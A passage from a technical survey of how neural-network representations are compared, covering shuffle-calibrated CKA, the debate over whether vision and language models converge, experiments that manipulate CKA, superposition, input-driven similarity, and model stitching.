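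With many inputs, σ can be very small. For debiased CKA on 1,024 inputs, searching 768 pairs would add only about 0.004 to the maximum score. The search is a bigger problem with ordinary CKA, because each pair of layers has its own baseline and the maximum tends to come from a pair with a high baseline.

### Calibrating any score by shuffling

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any score with a maximum of 1:

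1. Calculate the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and calculate the score again. Repeat this 200 to 500 times.
3. Put all the scores in one list, including s, and find the threshold τ that only the top 5% exceed.
4. Calculate the calibrated score:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A perfect score stays at 1, and a score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. If τ = 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. The p-value is the share of scores in the list that are at least as high as s, so with 500 shuffles it can't be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002.

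To calibrate a maximum over layers, one applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, finds the new maximum, and builds the list of null scores from these maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers first and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because the result still rises with the number of layers. The procedure takes little compute for CKA and nearest neighbors, since a shuffle only relabels tables that have already been computed. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA.

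Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on independent random layers with 128 to 2,048 neurons and 128 to 4,096 inputs, drawn from Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions. Raw CKA rose with the number of neurons per input, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. The false-positive rate was at most 5%, as intended. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. When they added noise until a shared signal was no longer detectable, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, but calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. Calibrated CKA closely matched Murphy and colleagues' debiased version, which is reassuring because the two corrections work differently.

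### Are capable models converging?

The best-known use of similarity scores is Huh and colleagues' argument that neural networks are converging. Their strongest claim is that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even different kinds of data, are approaching a single statistical model of reality. Pictures and text both come from the same world, so a model that gets better at either should capture more of that world. Huh and colleagues add that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. Larger models can also represent more functions, which makes them more likely to find the same best solution.

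Huh and colleagues also found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations. Language models that aligned better with a vision model also did better on common-sense and math questions. They accept that different sensors may capture different information, which could limit the convergence. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its color.

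Gröger and colleagues repeated the language-vision comparison with calibrated scores. They used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, 12 language models from three families, and 17 vision models from five, which makes 204 pairs of models. The layers had between 0.19 and 8 neurons per input, so the baselines for ordinary CKA could differ widely. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability:

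| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual neighbors (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbors (k = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the trend in global measures "largely disappears" and that models are converging only on local neighborhoods. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because Huh and colleagues named their hypothesis after Plato.

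CKA and nearest neighbors clearly differ, but a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend. The correlations are also less precise than 204 pairs might suggest, because the pairs use only 12 language models. The Procrustes figures come from 48 pairs, with vision models from one family. On those pairs, linear CKA fell from 0.92 to 0.31, a much bigger drop than on the full set.

Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart they are. Their evidence is that RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel (σ = 0.1) was not significant for most pairs. This is weak evidence, because such a narrow kernel makes almost every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix close to zero, leaving little to compare.

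### Replies and larger tests

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the point about distances more directly, on the same 204 pairs and with the same calibration. It gave a shared neighbor less weight if the neighbor's distance differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference in distance cuts a neighbor's weight to about 0.39, the average score fell to 39% of its original value. At a setting ten times stricter, it fell to 6%, and the trend with capability weakened too.

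You et al. disagree that the convergence is only local. They compared the models' minimum spanning trees, each of which connects all n inputs using the n − 1 links with the smallest total length. The share of links two models have in common also rose with capability. However, Shi et al. point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor. Such links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor result with k = 1.

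Shi and colleagues object mainly to calibrating the maximum. For mutual neighbors, all pairs of layers have the same baseline, so calibration lowers every model's score in much the same way. For ordinary CKA, the threshold follows the highest baseline among all pairs of layers, which can grow with model size even if a different pair matches best. Suppose a small model has a maximum of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger one has 0.55 and 0.42. The larger model has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score, 0.22 compared with 0.29.

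They found this pattern in real models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA score, averaged over vision models:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the baseline. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three model sizes, too few for a significant trend.

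The results for debiased CKA are hard to reconcile. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06, as expected for a score whose baseline is already zero, but Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01.

Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models, and the nearest-neighbor trend can depend on this step. When Shi and colleagues skipped it and compared the middle layers of BLOOMZ models with those of vision models, the trend for mutual neighbors went from 0.84 to −0.92.

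*Back into Plato's Cave* tests the neighbor result on much larger datasets. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbors (k = 10) with 1,024 pairs, but only 0.8% with 15 million. The chance baseline also falls, but it started below 1%, so it can't explain the drop. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger datasets. When k was instead set to 1% of the inputs, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the dataset grew, and the trend with capability, which had weakened on a million pairs at k = 10, returned.

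Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the drop occurs because neighbors are closer in larger datasets. Their results show that the drop also depends on the models. As the number of pictures grew from 256 to 16,384, the overlap for k = 10 hardly changed for Pythia models that differed only in random seed, but fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 between vision and language models.

The trend may also be leveling off. *Back into Plato's Cave* tests 55 language models, including recent ones, and finds that the best performers on reasoning and knowledge tests align with vision models less than Huh and colleagues' trend predicts. The trend partly continues on the benchmarks closest to next-word prediction. Overall, the evidence that vision and language models are converging on the same detailed representation is weak.

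### Why independence is a weak null hypothesis

All 204 pairs in Gröger and colleagues' reanalysis were significantly related by both global and local measures. This is unsurprising because the pictures and captions describe the same things. Any feature that affects both networks, such as whether a person is present, makes their representations dependent. Two networks that receive identical inputs have even more in common, and their representations are almost never independent.

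Rejecting independence is therefore far from showing that one layer determines the other. Suppose two layers each have 100 independent neurons and share exactly one, so their true CKA is 0.01. On 1,024 inputs, a debiased CKA of that size is about seven standard deviations above the baseline, so the test would nearly always detect a relationship. Yet each layer lacks 99 of the other's 100 variables. Similarly, sharing 0.8% of neighbors among 15 million inputs is about 12,000 times the chance level, but more than 99% of the neighbors differ.

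Calibration doesn't correct a measure's other faults either. The mismatched pair from the previous section, (10a, b) and (10a, c), has a linear CKA of 0.9999 and a baseline of about 0.001 on 1,024 inputs, so its calibrated score is still 0.9999. A calibrated score of zero doesn't rule out determination, since the true linear CKA is zero in the earlier example of Y = X².

Gröger and colleagues fed the same random numbers into two networks with independent random weights, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. That result can't hold in general. If the inputs have p independent coordinates and each layer consists of d random weighted sums of them, the true CKA is about d/(d + p), which is near zero only if p is much larger than d. If d is at least p, the two layers determine each other. Real pictures vary mostly along a few directions, so untrained networks that process them will usually be related.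 Comparing two untrained networks therefore gives a stricter baseline than shuffling.

### When shuffling gives the wrong baseline

The guarantee on false positives assumes the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if the layers were unrelated, every way of pairing their rows would be equally likely. This assumption fails when inputs come in groups. Suppose we record activations for 10,000 words from 100 documents. Words from the same document tend to have similar activations, so the data behave more like 100 observations than 10,000. Shuffling individual words breaks up the documents and makes the chance scores vary too little, so an accidental resemblance between a few documents can look significant.

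Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. Moving whole documents tests for any relationship at all, while shuffling words only within each document tests for a relationship beyond the document level. Shuffling within groups is also useful for pictures grouped by class. It leaves the class labels matched, so a score above the shuffled baseline means the networks share something other than the labels. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports such agreement within single classes of ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, where RSA between a vision model and language models that read detailed captions reached 77–85% of its level between two vision models.

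## Controlled changes to the network and to the inputs

Shuffling tests how a score behaves when two layers are unrelated. To test the score on related layers, researchers alter a representation in a known way and check whether the score changes. They can also change the inputs while keeping the networks fixed.

### Deleting components and changing seeds

A useful measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested linear CKA, PWCCA and the Procrustes distance against this standard, mostly using BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

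The first test changed only the random seed. For five pairs of BERT copies, it compared each layer of one copy with every layer of both copies. By PWCCA, a copy's seventh layer was closer to every other layer in that copy than to the other copy's seventh layer. CKA did better, placing the seventh layer closer to the other copy's seventh layer than to layers 4 and 10 of its own copy. The Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five positions apart.

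The second test deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, Ding and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. They counted the damage as detected once the changed layer was further from the original than two copies with different seeds were from each other. These are the results for the last layer, where the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion and guessing would give 50%:

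| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed most of the damage because it weights each direction by its variance, and the deletions started with the directions that vary least.

Each measure had failed one test, but both tests relied on intuitions about which changes matter. Ding and colleagues therefore measured abilities directly. They took a collection of representations, picked the one with the highest accuracy on some task, and calculated the distance from it to each of the others. They then checked how well these distances tracked the differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations:

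| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components (BERT) | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
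| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed (image classifiers) | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

No measure was best in every row. The Procrustes distance was close to the best in the first three, and all the measures did badly in the last three.

The results in the third row also cast doubt on the first test. Those 100 networks differed only in their fine-tuning seed, yet their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances between the networks correlated with these differences in accuracy, even though Ding and colleagues calculated the distances on ordinary sentences. So some of the sensitivity to seeds that had counted against PWCCA reflected real differences between the networks.

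### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Their benchmark has six tests, most of which compare the last hidden layers of trained classifiers:

| Test | What a good measure should find |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Networks with a larger gap in accuracy are less similar |
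| Outputs | Networks that disagree more on individual inputs are less similar |
| Random labels | Networks trained with the same share of random labels are more alike than networks trained with different shares |
| Shortcuts | The same, for artificial hints that give away the label more or less reliably |
| Augmentation | The same, for the amount of distortion added to the training data |
| Layers | Nearby layers of a network are more similar than distant ones |

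The first two tests use the networks' predictions as the standard, but two networks can predict differently because of their final classifiers rather than the representations that feed them. The other four rely on how the researchers built the networks, so they are only as reliable as the assumption that networks built alike have similar representations.

Some of these assumptions are wrong for a test of determination. Two networks that rely on different hints may still both represent both hints, in which case each network's internal variables could determine the other's. A perfect measure of determination would then fail the shortcut test. It could also fail the layer test, as it could fail Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers across seeds.

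Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general ground truth for similarity, since networks can differ in many ways, including accuracy, robustness and the features they use. We shouldn't expect a single measure to perform best on all six tests, and none did so on every test in Ding and colleagues' smaller set.

### Moving CKA almost at will

A year after Ding and colleagues' tests, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how to change linear CKA without changing what a network does. They take a layer X and make a copy in which some inputs keep their vectors, while all the others move a distance c in the same direction. If S is the group that stays put and ρ is its share of the inputs (at most half), then as c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

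ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

where the means are of centered activation vectors and D is the layer's effective dimension, defined in the section on null tests. When c is large, nearly all the variance in the copy is the difference between the inputs that moved and those that didn't. CKA then depends only on how much of the original layer's variance lies between those two groups, and usually this is very little.

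The formula also covers a single outlier. Once we subtract the averages, moving one input in one direction is the same as moving all the others in the opposite direction, so ρ is 1/n. In a layer with an effective dimension of 20, as we move one typical input out of 10,000 farther away, CKA falls towards √20/10,000, or about 0.0004, even though the other 9,999 vectors are the same in both layers.

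To test the formula, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Linear CKA soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA fell just as far for the wider kernels they tried and stayed the same only for a narrow kernel, which compares each point with its closest neighbors.

They then moved the activations for one class of images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to almost zero, although a single linear classifier could classify images from both versions of the layer with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one image also lowered CKA drastically, but they had to be moved much further.

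In their last experiment, Davari and colleagues used training to find the changes. They took a network that was 85.9% accurate and trained it further to keep its outputs the same while making the CKA scores between its layers match a chosen target. They could make all the layers look similar under CKA (85.5% accuracy) or all look different (85.4%). They could also arrange the scores into pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracy still above 85%. When they plotted the last hidden layer of a network trained to make its layers look similar, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. This is the kind of change the theorem describes, though it was not one of the training goals.

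CKA gave misleading values in all of these experiments. The experiments show that CKA can be nearly independent of the networks' behavior, but not how often ordinary training produces such a mismatch. Davari and colleagues accept that the most troublesome changes may never occur in many applications. They recommend using several measures and being especially careful with networks whose training history is unknown.

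### How far function constrains representation

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives which representations are compatible with a given function in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step. In these networks, the output weights can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden layer.

Suppose the task is to copy two independent inputs, a and b, each with variance 1. One network has the hidden layer (a, b). Another has (10a, b) and divides the first neuron's value by 10 to produce the output. Both networks copy the inputs perfectly, but their linear CKA is 0.71, as we saw for the rescaled pair. Braun and colleagues derive all the solutions to such tasks and find that the hidden geometry can be nearly arbitrary. In one example, where a network had to place items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly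 while the hidden vectors traced the outline of an elephant.

Solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights are more constrained. The training data fix the table of similarities between inputs, and only a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer remains free. The same is true of solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared activations and squared output weights, although the table may be different.

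Whether real networks end up near these solutions depends on what training rewards. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network towards them, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. In the copying example, adding a little independent noise to every weight causes about 25 times as much error in the second network as in the first, mainly because the large activation 10a multiplies the noise in the output weights. Their simulations suggest that the same principles hold in nonlinear networks.

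Geometric scores therefore partly measure how efficiently or robustly a network computes a function, as well as which function it computes. Linear determination varies less between solutions. If the task depends on every direction in which the inputs vary, the hidden layers of any two perfect solutions are linear functions of each other, whatever their geometry, and CCA would be 1. This guarantee doesn't hold if the inputs also vary in ways that don't matter for the task, because one network may discard variation that another keeps.

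### Identical features in superposition

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, is a second reason scores can be low. Each feature has its own direction in the layer, but the directions overlap because they can't all be perpendicular. Two networks could store the same features but overlap them differently.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, model a layer as y = Az, where z holds n independent features and A is a matrix with m rows, one for each neuron, with m smaller than n. They prove that with many inputs, linear CKA and a version of RSA based on dot products both approach

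tr(GₐG_b) / √(tr(Gₐ²) tr(G_b²)), where G = AᵀA

The entries of G are the dot products between the features' directions, so CKA depends on how each network arranges those directions. If the directions are random and independent in the two networks, CKA is about m/(m + n). With m = 100 neurons and n = 1,000 features, two networks with identical features would have a CKA of only about 0.09. Linear regression does no better, because 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional feature space explain about a tenth of the variance in another 100.

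The scores can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Suppose two other networks each have 500 neurons and 1,000 features, but share only half of those features. By the same calculation, their CKA is about 0.17, nearly twice that of the pair with identical features. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found that pairs sharing only some features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them but compressed them more.

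The compressed features may still be recoverable if only a few are active at a time. A classic result in compressed sensing guarantees that about k ln(n/k) neurons are enough, up to a constant factor, when k of n features are active. For 10 active features out of 1,000, this formula gives about 46.

Liu and colleagues tested recovery with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. They trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to compress and recover the same known features. As compression increased, linear regression became less accurate at predicting one network's raw activations from the other's. But the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly, until there were too few neurons for recovery. Autoencoders trained without access to the true features restored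 most of the lost similarity. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar gains in toy models, between trained vision networks, and between vision networks and brain recordings.

The evidence from pretrained networks is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues compared the image models DINO and CLIP, using an autoencoder to recover features from each. In most layers, one model's features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, the researchers had trained the two autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features, with twice as many features as neurons. A nonlinear map trained to predict another network's activations should often do better than a linear one, whether or not either network uses superposition.

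If superposition is common, it could be another reason larger models look more alike. They have more neurons per feature, so they distort the geometry less, and their similarity scores can rise even if the features they share stay the same. This would be a real effect on the geometry, unlike the chance inflation that shuffling corrects.

### A few images that dominate the score

The remaining experiments keep the networks fixed and change the inputs. In very deep or wide image classifiers, CKA often rates a long run of consecutive layers as nearly identical. These layers form a bright square on a chart comparing every pair of layers, so researchers call this a block structure. It could mean that most of those layers do nothing new. But the layers in a block look very different from the corresponding layers of a network trained from another seed.

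Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of images. In the layers that form a block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, so CKA between two of these layers is close to the squared cosine between their first components. A few images have values along this component that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in another copy trained from a different seed.

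Removing the 10% of test images with the largest values eliminated the block in all three networks, and in one of them removing 1% was enough. Nguyen and colleagues also made solid-color images, each using the color of a single pixel from a dominant image. Solid blue strongly activated the first network's layers but solid white did not, and the reverse was true of the second network.

The same few images therefore make layers within one network look alike and two networks look different. They resemble the inputs that Davari and colleagues moved, except that here the shift came from ordinary training. The dominant images also affected the RBF and cosine versions of CKA, though the blocks were less pronounced.

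The blocks seem unnecessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues penalized networks whenever one component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance, which removed the blocks without reducing accuracy. Randomly altering the colors of the training images also weakened the blocks. The study covered large networks trained on fairly small datasets, so it doesn't show how common dominant inputs are in large language models. A simple check is to remove the inputs with the largest activations and recalculate the score.

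### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two pictures that are nearly the same, pixel for pixel, usually have similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that this inflates CKA and RSA. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of an image classifier, and compared their first layers on 20 pictures. CKA was 0.99 between the two random networks, but only 0.95 between the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar pictures.

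Their correction starts with the table of similarities between the inputs themselves, K⁰. For each network's table K, they find the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best and subtract it:

corrected K = K − αK⁰

They then remove any negative eigenvalues from the two corrected tables and calculate CKA. The score falls to 0.43 for the random networks but only to 0.72 for the related ones.

Twenty pictures are few enough that chance can also inflate CKA, but a larger test supports the correction. Cui and colleagues compared 50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and counted a pair as detected if its score was above the usual range for pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the ImageNet classifier's weights or shuffling those weights. In the fourth of the networks' eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA detected none of the pairs when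 one kind of random network set the range and 28% when the other did, while corrected CKA detected every pair in both cases. From the fifth block on, neither version detected more than a few percent.

They also fine-tuned a multilingual language model on the same task in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. One would expect the model to change more for languages less like English. The correlation between a language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 after the correction. With only four languages, the size of this improvement is uncertain. In another test, the correction hardly helped predict which classifiers would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, raising the average correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

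The original 0.99 is misleading if we want to know whether two networks learned the same thing, because the random ones had lost whatever they had learned. A high score may still be appropriate for testing whether the layers are functions of each other, because random early layers preserve much of the input, so each may well determine the other to a good approximation. This probably also explains why Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a normal classifier, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, although the filters in those layers looked completely different.

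### From one dataset to another

One pair of models may be more alike than another pair on one dataset but not on the next. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested this with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. They calculated CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between each pair of datasets. A high correlation means that the relative similarities are consistent across the two datasets, even if the scores are higher on one.

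How well the similarities carried over depended mainly on the models' training objective, and much less on their size and architecture. The similarities of self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were more consistent than those of models trained to classify images or to match images with text.

Similarity varied most between datasets for pairs with moderate average similarity. This is probably partly because CKA can't exceed 1, so a pair with an average near 1 has little room to vary. Average similarities from RBF CKA and RSA correlated strongly with those from linear CKA, so switching among these measures would not have removed the dependence on the dataset.

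Ciernik and colleagues also asked whether models with similar representations perform similarly on a task. The link was strong for datasets of natural images from a single domain, highly variable for datasets that mix domains, and consistently weak for specialized images such as medical scans, so a study that used only one dataset could have found a strong link or a weak one.

### Which vowels to compare

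It is hard to tell which dataset gives the right answer unless the answer is already known, as it is in the rare case of speech. Phoneticians can place every vowel on a chart using its two lowest resonant frequencies, which signal processing recovers from a recording without any of the models under test. Khaous and Wisniewski used these charts as a reference for 27 representations in 15 languages. They averaged each representation over all recordings of a vowel, then used RSA to compare the distances between these averages with the distances between vowels on the chart.

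Pretrained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90. Simple spectral features, which are not learned, scored 0.85, untrained networks 0.50 and an image model 0.33. The effect of interest was the small gap between the pretrained models and the spectral features.

To see how much this gap depends on the choice of vowels, Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of each of six sizes from the 28 vowel categories of English. Two draws of five vowels gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, while the gap itself was only 0.0545. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about a third of the draws would favor the spectral features. The number of vowels hardly affected the average gap, which changed by only 0.005 between five vowels and 28.

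Five vowels give only ten distances to correlate, so some of this variation comes from the small sample. The rankings of the 27 representations were more stable with larger sets, with a correlation of 0.97 between two draws of 20 vowels, compared with 0.54 between two draws of five. But several languages, including Spanish, have only about five vowels. Restricting the draws to sets as spread out as the vowels of real languages removed only a fifth of the variation.

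Two other routine decisions also changed the results:

- **Merging categories.** Combining the 28 English vowels into 12 raised the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average but the six strongest by only 0.03. The lead of a strong pretrained model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.
- **Dropping short recordings.** Researchers often discard very short vowels because their frequencies are hard to measure. In Polish, the one language where the spectral features were ahead, changing the cutoff from 0 to 100 milliseconds moved the gap from −0.047 to −0.002.

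A different measure would not have helped much. Khaous and Wisniewski expressed the gap as a share of the distance between an untrained network's score and a perfect score, and got 9.4% with RSA, 8.7% with CKA and 6.7% with the Procrustes distance. All three measures are computed on a set of vowels chosen beforehand, so their invariances cannot correct that choice. The result about subsets comes from English alone, and the exact numbers may not apply outside speech.

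### Which failures would affect an information-theoretic test

Some of these failures come from changes in geometry alone, which would not affect whether H(B|A) is zero. When a class of images moves away from the rest without landing on other vectors, we can undo the move, so the old and new layers determine each other. Outliers and dominant images also matter less because H(B|A) is an average over inputs, where 1% of the images have 1% of the weight, however large their activations are.

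Estimators can reintroduce these problems because a few extreme inputs can stretch the range of the bins or account for most of the variance used to compute R².

Superposition would not affect an unrestricted test either, provided that the features can be recovered from both layers, but it does affect tests that allow only linear maps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which one dimension stores two features that are rarely active. For instance, a neuron could hold one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative one. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU step recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

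An unrestricted test would be worse than CKA at detecting deleted components. After Ding and colleagues removed 97% of a layer's components, the remaining two dozen almost certainly still gave every sentence its own vector. The original layer would therefore still be a function of the damaged one on those sentences, even though the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. A measure of usable information would detect the loss if it were defined with the same linear probe.

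The choice of inputs affects every test, including a perfect calculation of H(B|A). If B = f(A) on a set of inputs, the same f works on every subset, so a clear failure on one dataset rules out exact determination on any larger collection that includes it. Success on one dataset may not extend to new kinds of input. For approximate determination, if H(B|A) is at most ε bits on the whole set, it is at most ε/q bits on a subset that makes up a fraction q of the inputs. An average of 0.05 bits is therefore compatible with as much as 0.5 bits on a tenth of the data. Geometric scores follow no such rule; CKA, for example, can rise or fall when we add or remove inputs.

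Similarity inherited from the inputs also affects information-theoretic tests, but Cui and colleagues' solution, subtracting a multiple of the input's similarity table, has no direct equivalent there. The natural counterpart would be the mutual information that remains once we know the input, I(A;B|X), but this is always zero for networks without internal randomness, because the input completely determines both layers. The subtraction avoids this problem only because it removes just a small part of what the input explains. For an information-theoretic test, it is more informative to compare the result with that for untrained networks.

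Averaging over categories makes an unrestricted test meaningless. Twenty-eight vowels give 28 average vectors, which all differ in almost any representation, so each such representation would determine every other. A researcher would have to test individual recordings to avoid this, and the result would still depend on which recordings the cutoff for short vowels had removed.

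## Stitching experiments: running one network on another's activations

Model stitching tests whether one network's later layers can work with another network's variables. The measures so far can't show this because they only compare recorded activations. Stitching feeds the activations of one network, the sender, through a small trained layer into the later layers of another, the receiver, and measures how well the combined network does its task.

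### How to stitch two networks

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Choose layer i in the sender A and layer j in the receiver B. Keep A's layers up to i and B's layers after j.
3. Put a new layer S, the stitch, between them:

output = B₍after j₎( S( A₍up to i₎(x) ) )

4. Train S and nothing else.
5. Compare the accuracy on new inputs with that of B on its own. The loss of accuracy is the stitching penalty.

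The stitch is usually linear, because a more powerful layer could learn the task by itself. In image networks, it is typically a 1×1 convolution, which mixes a layer's channels the same way at every position in the image. In transformers, the same linear map applies to every token.

There are two main ways to train S. Task-loss matching trains it so that the stitched network gives the right labels, or the same outputs as B. Direct matching ignores the task and makes S(A(x)) as close as possible to B's own activations for the same input. This is linear regression, and B's later layers are used only afterwards, to measure accuracy. The two methods can give very different results because many activations lead to the same label. Task-loss matching therefore tests only for information about the task, as in Almudévar and Ortega's proof linking it to usable information.

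### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, which gets 43% of ImageNet test images wrong. They replaced its first layers with those of three other networks and trained the stitch on ImageNet labels. One sender had also learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one from both. The table gives the error rates:

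| Stitched after layer | ImageNet sender | Sender trained on both | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a trained stitch, the error was above 99%, as expected if the networks order their channels differently. The early layers were nearly interchangeable regardless of the sending network's training data, but the later layers of the Places network fit much worse.

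In the first paper on the subject, Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted maps that undo the effect of flipping an image upside down. From the third layer on, maps fitted to the activations reconstructed them more accurately than maps trained on the task, but gave more classification errors.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching as a measure of similarity to test whether successful networks all learn roughly the same representations (the "Anna Karenina" scenario) or each learns its own (the "snowflake" scenario). They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from different seeds, using several designs, including a 164-layer network and a vision transformer. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. On ImageNet, they stitched networks that had learned their features without labels into a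 network trained with labels, which lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points.

Early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one but not the reverse. Surprisingly, the first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects, or trained on labels that were half random, could replace the first half of a normal ten-class classifier with little loss of accuracy.

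Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions the same year, using three image networks. Task-loss matching between two seeds of ResNet-20 kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and 80% of it in the worst case, after the first convolution. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but collapsed at others.

### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Bansal and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with labels to one that had learned its features without them. CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Between a network trained on 5,000 images and one trained on 25,000, CKA fell as low as 0 at some layers, even though the second network's layers worked well in the first.

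They argue that CKA was wrong in these cases. Adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitch can ignore the new neurons. They conclude that the networks trained with and without labels differ only in directions that don't matter for classification.

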